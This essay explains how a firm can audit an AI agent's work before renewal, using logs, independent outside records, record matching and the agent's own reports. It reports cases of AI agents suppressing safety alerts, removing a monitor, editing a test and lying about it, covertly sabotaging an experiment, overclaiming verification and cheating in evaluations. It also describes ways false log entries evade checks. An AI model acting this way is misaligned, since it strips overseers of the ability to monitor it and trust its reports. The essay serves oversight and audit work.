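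Better protection of the agent's log doesn't ensure that the log is complete. Nian and colleagues rank logs by protection, from unprotected to append-only, hash-chained and finally signed. Even a signed log can pass every integrity check while missing a violation, because leaving an action out doesn't invalidate any signature or fingerprint. Zhao cites one experiment, by Dai and colleagues, in which a hash chain over a harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

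*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* deals with omissions, and *Record Sufficiency* extends the argument to false entries. A procedure that reads only the record cannot distinguish a true record from a false one of the same form. *Record Sufficiency* includes a false decision record that passes all four of the paper's automatic checks.

An independent record makes it possible to support a claim but doesn't guarantee support. The mail gateway's record supports the claim that every email complied only if no email can bypass the gateway and someone finds that they all complied.

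### Admissions and clean reports

A self-report comes entirely from the audited party, so the proof applies to it directly. Suppose the claim is that the invoice agent granted no discounts. If the agent writes "I granted no discounts", the claim is undecidable on that evidence alone, because an agent that had granted one could have written the same sentence. If it writes "I gave one customer 5% off", that admission contradicts the claim. Under these assumptions, an admission can count against renewal, but a clean report can't establish compliance by itself.

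Real agents break one of the assumptions, because they sometimes record things they didn't do, like the coding agent that reported passing tests it had never run. This doesn't make a clean report more reliable, since it only adds possible histories in which the report is wrong, but it does make admissions less reliable. The agent that told its owner it had deleted a secret email was wrong, and an invoice agent could be wrong about a discount. The finance director should look up the customer in the ledger before holding the discount against the agent. This is quick, because an admission usually includes enough detail to find the record.

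The asymmetry can also give agents an incentive to hide violations. An approver who punishes admissions and accepts clean reports will end the mandates of agents that disclose their violations and renew the mandates of those that don't. The proof doesn't justify this, because it makes a clean report undecidable and so no better than an unexamined one. An approver who follows the proof would check both kinds of agent against the same outside records, and could then give some credit for candour to those that disclosed violations.

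### Proof and probability

A sensible objection is that firms renew contracts with suppliers and staff without proof, because things have gone well so far and will probably continue to. A rule that must never be wrong is a much higher standard. Zhao's verdicts also leave out sampling and materiality, which auditors use to reach conclusions without examining everything.

Self-reports do carry information, as the objection says. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled robots by writing code and ended each attempt by claiming success or failure, without seeing the result of an independent check. An agent labelled Astra claimed success in 98.2% of its successful attempts and 15.0% of its failed ones. Its claim was therefore about 6.5 times as likely after a success as after a failure, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 87%. The two agents labelled Opus claimed success in 97.3%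 and 88.2% of successful attempts and in 34.2% and 26.8% of failed ones, so their claims would raise a 50% chance to 74% and 77%, respectively.

These agents were reporting whether a task had worked, and cameras and sensors helped them judge. The formula used earlier for completion claims also applies to compliance if c is the chance that the agent complied and f is the chance that it leaves a violation out of its report. Suppose the finance director thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent granted no discounts. A clean report raises this to 98% if the agent omits one violation in ten, and to 89% if it omits half. If the agent omits them all, it stays at 80%.

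So the conclusion depends on f, which the director can't learn by reading reports. Estimating f requires cases in which someone compared an agent's report with a record that would have shown the violation. This part of Zhao's argument still holds when the standard is probability rather than proof. An approver can do without an independent record for this quarter only by relying on independent records from other quarters or other agents. Even then, the measured f may be too low if the tests involved short tasks and the mandate involved three months of work.

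A track record made up of self-reports has the same weakness. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking its mandate in any quarter, and is equally likely to be the kind that reports every violation or the kind that reports none. After one clean report, the chance that the quarter contained a hidden violation is about 5%. After ten clean reports in a row, the chance for the latest quarter is about 7%. It rises because an agent that disclosed its violations would probably have disclosed one by now. This example assumes a fixed rate of violations. If the agent might also be one that hardly ever breaks its mandate, a clean run would be evidence of that too, and no one could tell from the reports alone which explanation was right. Checking all ten quarters against the bank statements would distinguish the two.

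Auditors of company accounts take this view of self-reports even though they work with probabilities. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, requires only a "reasonable basis" for the auditor's opinion. But answers from company staff aren't sufficient on their own, and more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580* (2011), the New Zealand version of an international standard, covers written statements by a company's managers. These are necessary evidence but never sufficient alone, and even reliable statements don't reduce the other evidence the auditor must gather. If a statement conflicts with other evidence and the auditor can't resolve the conflict, the auditor must reconsider how far to trust everything else the managers have said. A finance director who finds one undisclosed discount has similar grounds for doubting the rest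 of the agent's report.

### Matching the record to the claim

Checking a claim about actions, such as "the agent agreed no plan longer than six months", requires both the log and a record from a component that the action must pass through. Both must include the details that the rule depends on. Zhao points out that a current draft standard for agent identity requires logs to include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. The records also need to include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that changed the text of an email and tried again after a policy check blocked it. An auditor who sees only the second attempt can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the rule. Similarly, the invoice agent might propose a nine-month plan, be blocked, and then offer the customer two consecutive plans that total nine months.

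A claim about results needs a record of the result itself and a standard that the agent didn't choose. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 command-line tasks that one combination of model and harness had failed. In 35 of them the agent finished with a report, and in all 35 reports it claimed to have verified every requirement. The agent had done some checking, but it couldn't see the graders' criteria and had to make up its own. In one report it claimed that an image was pixel-perfect, but the image failed the grader's check of that property. The review covered only failures, so it can't show how reliable such claims are in general, but it shows that "verified" may mean "passed a test that the agent designed".

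*StateAct* (2026) describes a check that avoids this problem. When an agent declares a task finished, a separate checker receives only the original instruction and access to the machine, so the agent's messages, plan and reasons for stopping can't influence it. The checker has to find the file or database that the instruction named, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If the result falls short, the agent tries to fix it, up to three times. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is to compare the July list with the bank statement before reading what the agent wrote about its collections.

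The best evidence of the agent's reasons for a choice is usually the log from the time of the decision. *Record Sufficiency* borrows this preference from administrative law, in which American courts judge an agency by the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust grounds it supplies later. A later explanation may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from a rationalisation. One of the paper's automatic checks flags any record made more than 24 hours after the decision, so it would flag an explanation in the agent's week-twelve report of a refusal from week two.

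The agent's own statement is still useful as evidence of its reasons. Under the standard on written statements, an auditor may be unable to get enough evidence of managers' intentions without asking them. The auditor can also check whether the managers have carried out their stated intentions in the past and whether other evidence conflicts with what they say. If the invoice agent writes that it refused plans to customers who had defaulted twice, the customer accounts show whether it applied that rule to everyone. This check can disprove the agent's stated reason but can't confirm it.

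A log of actions doesn't show work the agent failed to do, so the checker has to start from a list of what the agent should have done. Auditors test completeness in the same way, by tracing items from outside sources into the books. For each invoice on the 1 July overdue list, the finance director can look for a reminder in the mail archive or a payment at the bank. The agent probably neglected any invoice that has neither. The OverclaimBench researchers could count unread files because they had the full list of files before the agents started. A looser goal, such as improving relations with late payers, comes with no list, and unless the approver writes one before the work begins, the agent will decide what counts as finished.

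## Keeping a second record outside the agent

The second record has to be made while the agent is working. If the invoice agent sent emails in July by a route that kept no copies, the only evidence of them outside its own log is in the customers' inboxes. So before the mandate begins, the finance director has to decide which actions the firm will record, who will keep the record, and how to compare it with the log.

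Keeping a second record takes effort, and the firm has two easier options. It could protect the agent's log against later changes, or ask a careful reader to check the log for signs of trouble. Dai and colleagues tested both on coding agents before they tried a second record.

### Protecting the agent's own log

A review of the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the software writes that log itself. The other thirteen keep no comparable record. The main session records are weaker still, because in fourteen frameworks the software either keeps no durable session record or rewrites or deletes it in normal operation.

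A language model made these judgements, quoting a file and line for each, and a model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks. People rechecked this property only for the remaining framework, and they agreed with the first model. The audit left out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code, and it covered only what each framework keeps, not what a firm builds around it. For example, a firm that sends all its email through a gateway has part of a second record, whichever framework it uses.

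A hash chain is an obvious improvement to a log, but it doesn't show whether the log was accurate when it was written. Dai and colleagues added one to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then modified aider to write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing statement, which the model had never produced, that every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 logs because nobody had changed an entry after it was written.

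Logs can also be incomplete without sabotage. The released version of the SWE-agent harness rejects any reply containing several tool calls and saves no trace of it. GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls in 28 runs, and 37 of them (9%), from 19 of the runs, were missing from the logs. The model had sent 21 of the missing calls in the same reply as other calls, and 14 included a setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The remaining two are unexplained.

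These gaps can matter for a renewal because a rejected call shows what the agent tried to do, even though it has no effect on the outside world. If the invoice agent proposed a forbidden discount and a payment plan in the same reply, a harness like this would keep no record of the discount.

How often this happens depends on the model. By a slightly stricter count, SWE-agent's logs would have misled a reader in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. A firm that switches models halfway through a mandate could therefore end up with a less complete log even if it kept the same harness. The other four harnesses did much better, producing only 2 of the 33 misleading logs that Dai and colleagues found among 365 unaltered ones. Nothing in the misleading logs distinguished them from sound ones.

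### What a careful reader can find

To see how much a reader can learn from a log, the researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, eight rebuilt from real production failures and six taken from a standard benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the logs, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end, both of which came from outside the harness.

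With the log, Claude worked out what had been wrong with the code in 91% of runs, Gemini in 74% and DeepSeek in 81%. With only the final code, none did so in more than 17%. When the researchers replaced the log with the sandbox's own capture of processes, file changes and terminal output, the rates were 86%, 70% and 73%, respectively. An approver working only from outside records would lose some information, but not very much in these tasks.

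The models were much worse at judging their evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answer and mark the ones supported by something other than the agent's own words. A program then traced who had written each passage. The share of citations that Claude marked as having this support was 18 percentage points higher than the share the program found. The gap was 46 points for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. The program's standard was lenient, since it accepted tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to anything from outside the harness. So when a model reports that the log supports an agent's claim, it may well be citing the agent's own words.

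The readers also had to decide whether anyone had altered a log. For 115 logs, the researchers made a copy with one entry removed, rewritten or invented. They refined these changes until a Claude model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick out the altered one. Human readers judged the same logs, with three people reading each copy and the majority deciding.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered originals called altered |
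|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's detection rate was high because it flagged many logs as altered. If one log in ten were altered, a warning from Gemini would be right about 18% of the time, and a warning from Claude about 52%. If Claude finds nothing wrong, the chance that the log is altered falls only from 10% to about 6%, so the approver learns little from a clean verdict.

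The human majority noticed 19 of 41 invented entries, 16 of 46 omissions and only 7 of 28 rewritten entries. The models often missed omissions too. The researchers gave Claude and DeepSeek the falsified aider logs, mixed with honest ones, and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest logs.

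Both models did better with the invented statement about passing tests, which Claude questioned in all 14 logs and DeepSeek in 11. But Claude questioned it only because of what it was asked. When the researchers just asked what had happened in the run, Claude repeated the invented statement as the agent's own report every time. Anyone who uses a model to read a renewal file should therefore ask it outright which claims lack support.

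### Points that every action must pass

A second record needs to be made at a point the agent cannot avoid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the natural place to control an agent is the tool call, when its plan becomes a request to an outside system. Security engineers have long recommended checking every access when it happens instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start. The tool call is also a suitable place to record what the agent does, because the request already contains the operation, its target and its details.

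Dai and colleagues placed their recorder at two points that a harness has to use. One was a proxy, a relay between the harness and the model that copied every request and reply. The other was the sandbox, where a separate program noted each process that started and each file that changed. For an agent doing office work, the second point becomes a set of business systems:

| Point | What it records | What it leaves open |
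|---|---|---|
| Proxy between harness and model | Every request to the model and every reply | Whether the agent's statements are true |
| Mail gateway | Sender, recipient, time and content of each email | Messages sent by other routes |
| Accounts system | Each change to an invoice and the login that made it | Promises the agent has made but not entered |
| Bank | Payments received | Why the customer paid |

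The invoice agent should have its own email address and its own login to the accounts system, so that the email and accounts records distinguish its actions from those of staff. The firm should also block any route that bypasses the records. In 84 of their runs, Dai and colleagues confined the harness to a private network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other connection succeeded. An agent that sends email and reads accounts needs more exits, but the firm can put a recorder on each one.

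The US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA give similar advice for AI training and evaluation. Their voluntary guidance, published on 16 October 2026, recommends routing agents' network access through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

### Comparing the two records

Suppose the invoice agent's log lists 212 emails for August and the mail gateway lists 214. The log could simply be missing two emails, but it could also omit five that were sent and include three that were not. Comparing totals would not distinguish these cases, so someone has to match the entries one by one, checking for sent emails missing from the log and logged emails missing from the gateway's record.

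If S is the set of entries in the second record and L is the set in the log, then

S − L = entries missing from the log

L − S = entries in the log with nothing behind them.

In this example, S − L contains five emails and L − S contains three. If an email's text differs between the two records, each set contains one version of it.

Dai and colleagues automated the matching for coding agents. Their program splits a log into single messages, tool inputs and tool outputs, and looks for the exact text of each in the second record. It then searches the log for everything in the second record. Each log format needs its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines of code, and most need a few exemptions for text that a harness is allowed to add. An exemption depends only on where the text appears in the log, because otherwise a false entry could qualify by copying the right words.

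The fairest test used the 84 runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses. The researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run, then altered copies of 66 logs. The program found 64 of the alterations: all 19 invented entries, 16 of 17 rewritten ones and 29 of 30 omissions. It read each log without seeing the unaltered version, as an auditor would have to.

On the 84 unaltered logs, the search for entries that the second record didn't support raised no false alarms. With only 84 logs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3.5%. The search for missing entries correctly flagged 15 of these logs, the SWE-agent logs with missing calls. The program also flagged all 199 unaltered logs, including these 84, when each was compared with the second record of a different task, so the lack of false alarms wasn't simply because the program was too lax.

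In an earlier test on 115 altered logs from runs with DeepSeek, the program found 109 alterations. But with only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals, mostly because of tool outputs at the end of a run that the harness had never sent back to the model. After the researchers added exemptions for such cases, it flagged only one original. The finance director's team should expect similar false alarms at first, and could run the comparison on a trial week before the mandate starts to work out which exemptions it needs. If the team writes the exemptions at renewal, with the agent's results in front of it, it may explain away a real discrepancy.

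Just giving a reader the second record works less well. When Dai and colleagues gave it to the models along with the log, the models identified faults no more often than with the log alone, and most of what they quoted from it was the agent's own words. The researchers did not ask the models to look for alterations given both records, so a model might be able to do the matching. A program that matches text costs less to run and gives the same answer each time.

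### What the comparison misses

The program accepts any log entry whose text appears in the second record. To see whether someone could exploit this, Dai and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model the rules, the exemptions and the second record, and asked it to slip one false entry past the program in each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded. A stricter version of the program let each sentence in the second record support only one log entry, but it made an exception for repeated messages, and 25 of the 35 reused sentences still got through. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers made a one-line change that limited this exception to tool outputs, and the repaired version blocked all 50 remaining attempts. The change also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 honest logs from one harness.

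An invoice agent often reuses wording because much of its work is repetitive. It may send the same reminder to forty customers, so finding the reminder's text in the gateway's record is weak evidence that it sent a particular one. The recipient and time have to match too.

The problem is harder when false information enters the second record itself. In another experiment, the researchers changed a harness so that it replaced the output of failed tests with a passing result before either the model or the log received it. The false result passed through the proxy in the next request, so the copy of the model's traffic matched the log. But the sandbox had recorded that the test program ended with an error. Its record exposed all 11 runs in which the harness had hidden a failure, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be a payment tool that wrongly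 reports a debt as settled. The log, the model's traffic and the agent's report would all agree, and only the bank's record would differ.

Some content never reaches the second record. The last tool output of a run doesn't go back to the model, so the proxy never receives it, and the sandbox stores only whether the program succeeded. The one rewritten entry that the program missed in the 84-run test was of this kind.

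All the runs were short coding tasks, at most seven minutes long, under a single operator. Nobody has reported how well such a comparison works over three months. In two runs, aider asked the model to summarise the conversation so far but never wrote the summary to the log. This gap could become more common in longer runs, because an agent that works for months depends on many such summaries. An auditor trying to explain a mistake in week ten may need the summary from week six.

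Even records that match perfectly leave many questions unanswered. The proxy can show that the agent wrote "this customer has defaulted twice", but not whether that was true or was the real reason for refusing a plan. The gateway can show that a reminder went out, but not whether it upset the customer. To answer these questions, the approver has to ask the agent, check the accounts or speak to customers.

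### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

A second record also has to survive the agent's own work. In a preprint, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues report tests in which agents altered their own logs. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two coding agents had weakened the monitoring of AI misbehaviour during ordinary engineering jobs inside the company.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes both cases from OpenAI's report. On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in Slack, and told it not to post anything there. When the monitor stalled, the agent first decided that the ban didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed its decision and ordered the alerts suppressed, and the subagent emptied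 their recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that no messages had been sent.

Three days later, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from a reference version without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it softened that instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents treated this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. Astra reported that the work was done and didn't mention the monitor. When the user asked directly whether Astra had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

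OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet for why the agents did this. They may have failed to understand why monitoring mattered, or the models may tend to evade it. OpenAI plans tests to separate these explanations. Two cases are also too few to establish a rate. Entre Líneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol y GPT-6) desactivaron* reports that the monitoring system covered tens of millions of internal agent runs in its first five months, and that about a thousand conversations led to moderate alerts that people reviewed. That suggests serious misbehaviour is rare, but the count can't include work that an agent has moved out of the monitor's view.

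The two cases would look different at a renewal. The Sol agent left the record intact, so someone who read it later would have found the problem. Its report to the researcher was accurate but omitted the most important fact. With Astra, there would have been no monitoring record of the new system. The test that should have revealed this was useless because the agents could edit it.

Whoever keeps the second record should check regularly, from a system the agent can't change, that new entries are still arriving. For the invoice agent, the IT team could look each week for days when the accounts show new payment plans but the gateway shows no emails. If the team checks only at renewal, a gap that began in week two will leave most of the mandate undecidable.

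It also matters where the recorder runs. Entre Líneas reports that the monitor is more vulnerable in evaluation environments, where it runs inside the same service that handles requests to the model, so the agent can reach it. OpenAI also found several cases in which a monitored agent launched new software with monitoring switched off. An invoice agent could unintentionally cause the same gap by writing a small script that sends reminders every Monday. The script's emails may go unrecorded if the firm records email through a setting in the harness, but a mail gateway records them whichever program sent them.

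OpenAI has since told the automatic reviewer of its internal coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented case that monitoring is adequate for each type of work, and to shut down work that doesn't meet this requirement. These measures may well help, but a reviewer that judges each action can make mistakes, as the agents did. It's safer if the agent has no permission to change the recorder.

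### Who should hold the record

Whoever keeps the second record should not gain from a favourable result. The team that runs the agent may want the renewal as much as the agent's supplier does, so the IT department or the internal auditors are a better choice.

Technical permissions should keep the two records separate. In Dai and colleagues' first set-up, the harness had the same database login as the outside recorder and could have inserted entries under the recorder's name, although none of the five harnesses did. In later runs, the harness and the recorder had separate logins that could add entries but not change them. The database's owner could still have removed that protection, so a firm that controls both records can rewrite both.

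To guard against that, someone outside the firm needs a copy. In Dai and colleagues' study, the model provider had one. Within 24 hours, the researchers collected the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched theirs exactly. In later runs of two other harnesses, the provider could return only 72% and 74% of the calls. A finance director who plans to rely on a provider's copies should first check how long the provider keeps them and whether it keeps them all.

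Another approach is to deposit a fingerprint of the record with an outsider at regular intervals. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare several ways to do this and conclude that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit. Two organisations that have agreed on an auditor can use a public log or a timestamping service. Without an agreed auditor, they can publish the fingerprints on a public blockchain, which neither of them controls.

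In the authors' tests, their system detected every edit, deletion and reordering of past entries, with no false alarms. It can't replace a second record, though, because the recorder sits beside the agent and misses any action that doesn't reach it. The authors say they don't aim for completeness. If an attacker takes over the machine, the deposited fingerprints protect earlier entries, but later ones may be false. A published fingerprint shows that a record existed in a certain form on a certain date, which helps if the firm and its agent supplier later disagree about what the record contained.

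### What to store

The second record needs to include at least the details that the mandate's rules depend on. Nian and colleagues describe a log that lists an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the result. Such a log couldn't show whether the invoice agent had looked at accounts it had no legitimate reason to read.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose eight items for each action:

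- the action the model proposed
- the rules that software applied to it, and the result
- any human approval, including what the approver was shown
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and tool results the agent had used
- the versions of the agent and its tools
- the agent that delegated the work, and with what authority.

It helps to store the proposed action separately from the command that ran, because the harness may change or reject a proposal. The item on delegation would have helped in the Astra case, where the instruction about monitoring became weaker as it passed from one agent to another. Nian and colleagues add that a record should mark where each stage of the work begins and ends. Without those marks, an auditor who finds no approval can't tell whether nobody gave approval or nobody recorded it.

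Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the eight items because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid storing it. The Singapore consensus recommends logging reasoning and rejected plans. For renewal, there is a good case for keeping the reasoning where the contract allows. OpenAI describes how the Sol agent first accepted the safety alerts and then decided to suppress them, which would be hard to show from a list of actions alone. But an outside copy of the reasoning proves only that the model produced it at the time.

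A full copy of the invoice agent's traffic, however, would put customers' privacy at risk, because it would keep their debts, excuses and perhaps illnesses in a second place and for longer than the work requires. Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce this risk by storing the content separately from the permanent record, which holds only fingerprints of the content and basic details such as the tool and the time. The content is encrypted, with a separate key for each action. An auditor who needs three emails out of a thousand receives three keys and can use the fingerprints to confirm that the emails are genuine.

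The protection is weaker if a court or regulator demands the key for a whole batch, because that key opens everything in it. Encryption also makes routine checks harder, because searching the emails for promised discounts means decrypting every one. The firm could limit this problem by having the gateway extract the few details the mandate's rules depend on, such as the recipient and the length of a payment plan, and leave the rest encrypted until a discrepancy gives a reason to open it.

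### Costs and legal duties

Recording adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action for a system that checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record. Dai and colleagues' proxy added about 1.2 milliseconds to a model call. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports 0.048 milliseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event, and a charge of $2.30 to publish fingerprints for 100,000 events. The three systems do different amounts of work, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

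If the invoice agent takes 40,000 actions in three months, 8.3 milliseconds per action adds up to about five and a half minutes. At the rates in *Agent Flight Recorder*, the recorder would add about 20 megabytes of data, and publishing the fingerprints would cost less than a dollar. For nearly any office task, the added time, storage and expense are too small to affect the decision.

Storage can grow quickly if the recorder is badly designed. Dai and colleagues calculate that a second record needs to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the log it checks, but theirs took up 2.78 times as much. Two of the harnesses rewrite their entire log file at every step, and the recorder saved each new version. Without compression, those copies came to 7.6 times the size of the logs, even though no run lasted more than seven minutes. If a log grows steadily and the recorder saves all of it at each step,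 the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Over three months that would become unmanageable, so the recorder should save only the changes.

Most of the expense is likely to be people's time, because someone has to set up the agent's accounts, close the other routes, write the matching rules and investigate the discrepancies. For an agent that drafts internal notes, a second record may cost more than any mistake it could prevent. The invoice agent is a better candidate because it handles money and writes to customers, and the firm has a bank and probably a mail gateway that can supply independent records.

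European law will require logs for high-risk AI systems, but not what matters most here, a second record written by someone outside the system. From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 12 of the AI Act will require these systems to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the Act as adopted in 2024 oblige the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A firm could meet all three articles with a log like SWE-agent's, provided that it recorded the types of event the Act lists. Six months may also be too short, since a dispute over a payment plan from the first quarter could easily arise after the third renewal.

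## Asking the agent for its own account

Suppose the mail gateway shows that the invoice agent sent one customer two reminders in July and then no more. The agent may have lost track of the customer, or noticed that the invoice was wrong and set it aside. The answer may be somewhere in 40,000 log entries, but asking the agent is the quickest way to get it.

### The case for letting the agent write

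Logs are better at showing what an agent did than what it considered. If the agent decided against threatening a customer with court action, there is no email. If it sent a reminder while doubting that the debt was valid, the email looks the same as one sent without doubt. A log that includes the model's reasoning may contain these decisions and doubts, but they would be scattered over three months of entries. The agent can collect them on one page, along with its unfinished work.

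A report also saves a lot of reading. Someone who spent five seconds on each of the 40,000 entries would need about 55 hours.

Reports can also make checking more productive. Suppose the agent has made mistakes on 40 of 1,000 invoices. A checker who picks 50 invoices at random will find two mistakes on average. If the agent reports 20 of its mistakes, the checker can confirm them by looking up those 20 invoices. The report leaves out the other 20 mistakes, so the checker still needs to check invoices at random.

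A written account gives the firm statements to check against the records. A firm that never asks for one doesn't learn which agents disclose their failures, and that is worth knowing before giving an agent more freedom.

These arguments hold even if the approver doesn't believe the report, as long as the agent gives one with useful content. Whether it does depends a good deal on when and how someone asks.

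### Reports at different stages of a task

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether agents can report how far they have got with a task. They took a public benchmark in which an agent solves problems for simulated telecoms customers, and told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four labels. The labels meant that the agent needed more information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had finished. A program worked out the correct label by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the simulated system, without using the agent's label.

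Eleven models did the full set of tasks. Seven gave a label at least 93% of the time, and the other four hardly ever did. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right in more than 90% of cases before they acted and about 88% after they finished, but only 5.8% to 11.5% mid-task. When the five models that did worst mid-task gave a wrong label, they understated progress 82% to 90% of the time by naming a stage the agent had already passed. Otherwise, they claimed completion too early.

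Some newer models were instead less accurate once the task was complete. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right in 74% to 100% of mid-task cases but only 48% to 64% of completed ones, where every wrong label named an earlier stage. (Astra's figures ignore a formatting fault that would have made all its labels invalid.) The agents may have had a reason for this caution, since they often chose an earlier stage when they had passed the customer to a person or when the customer hadn't yet confirmed that the problem was solved.

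Opus 5 had falsely claimed a complete review in more than half of its incomplete OverclaimBench runs, but here it was too cautious. An approver can't correct for an agent's bias by discounting everything it reports, because the direction of the error depends on the question.

Ordinary conversations reach the middle of a task unpredictably, so Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted tasks that they could stop at chosen points. In one, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and notify the participants. If stopped after moving the meeting, the agent should report that work remains. Across 50,400 responses from seven models, six models were significantly more accurate at the end of a task than earlier, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The most extreme was Qwen3.5-35B, which was right 97.9% of the time when the task was done but less than 3% of the time when it was ready to act or halfway through.

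Most of these failures were not false reports. The agent left out the label, or it called the next tool when it should have stopped to report. A further test compared three kinds of report on nine models:

| What the agent had to provide | Correct, no reminder | Correct, with reminder | Correct at the end of the task, no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in its final reply only | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
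| A status sentence at each stage | 43.7% | 50.2% | 100.0% |
| A machine-readable label at each stage | 57.4% | 61.0% | 97.8% |

The models could produce all three kinds of report, but they often failed to do so while work remained. The 99.0% figure shows only that agents added the marker when they finished, not that their final replies were accurate.

A reminder placed just before the agent's answer helped a little, by at most 9.3 points in the seven-model test. At the two stages where agents most often acted when they should have reported, it cut silent omissions from 25.4% to 16.6% of cases. But agents still called a tool and skipped the report in about half of cases, with or without the reminder. Telling the model which stage it had reached also did little to close the gap, so not knowing the stage can't be the main cause.

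Asking a question on its own worked much better. When Wang and colleagues asked models only to identify the stage, the models answered all 2,654 requests and were right 98% of the time. The test was easy in one respect, because the correct answer was always the same. Still, a finance director who wants monthly reports would do better to have the harness pause the agent and ask than to put a standing instruction in the mandate.

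A missing report is also a poor reason to end a mandate. In another experiment, a run ended whenever the agent left out its label. Missing labels stopped 22.7% of runs, while false claims of completion stopped only 1.6%. Agents under this rule completed 40.8% of their tasks, compared with 53.8% under a rule that didn't use labels, although the two groups also had different instructions.

All of these were short tasks, and the labels were for software to read, so the percentages may not carry over to a quarterly report for a finance director.

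### Work that passes to someone else

An agent's report can also change when its responsibilities change, even if no more work has been done. Wang and colleagues stopped agents after the first of two steps, withdrew the tool for the second step, and added a note that another system would handle that step. The second step was still not done, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses across nine models. The rate rose for every model, by between 9 and 88 percentage points.

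Agents also reported more often after the changes, in 75.8% of responses compared with 30.7% before. In 85% of those reports, the agent said the task was complete. A follow-up tested the two changes separately and found that each made false completion more common.

The agents may have used "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do. That would be reasonable, but it would mislead an approver who wanted to know whether the work was done. Suppose the firm passes three disputed invoices to a solicitor in September and removes the invoice agent's access to them. The agent might report that it has dealt with all disputed invoices, even though no one has contacted the customers. The director should ask which invoices are still unpaid and who is responsible for each.

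### Direct questions

Specific questions can uncover things that an agent left out. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected to one of its team's experiments. It secretly replaced an input file with zeros, so the run finished normally but didn't make the change that the team had approved. While preparing its status report, the agent considered mentioning the replacement, but decided that it had been asked only for "a summary of the operations" and reported a successful run.

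The project lead then asked whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary had left out any local changes. The agent admitted what it had done and later wrote that the questions had left it "no room to lie by omission". This is a single transcript, which Lynch and colleagues chose for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often such questions work. In another case, a user asked OpenAI's Astra agent directly whether it had removed a monitor, and the agent falsely denied it.

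The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has asked several models similar questions. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model has to find a hidden string by hacking into a simulated system, within stated rules. Every model tried to break the rules at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking machines outside the task. When AISI asked about these attempts afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

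This suggests asking the agent only for facts and letting the director apply the rules. An agent that has misread a rule can honestly answer no to "Did you break any rules?", because answering requires it to judge whether a rule covered what it did. "List every price below the invoice amount that you offered" doesn't require that judgment.

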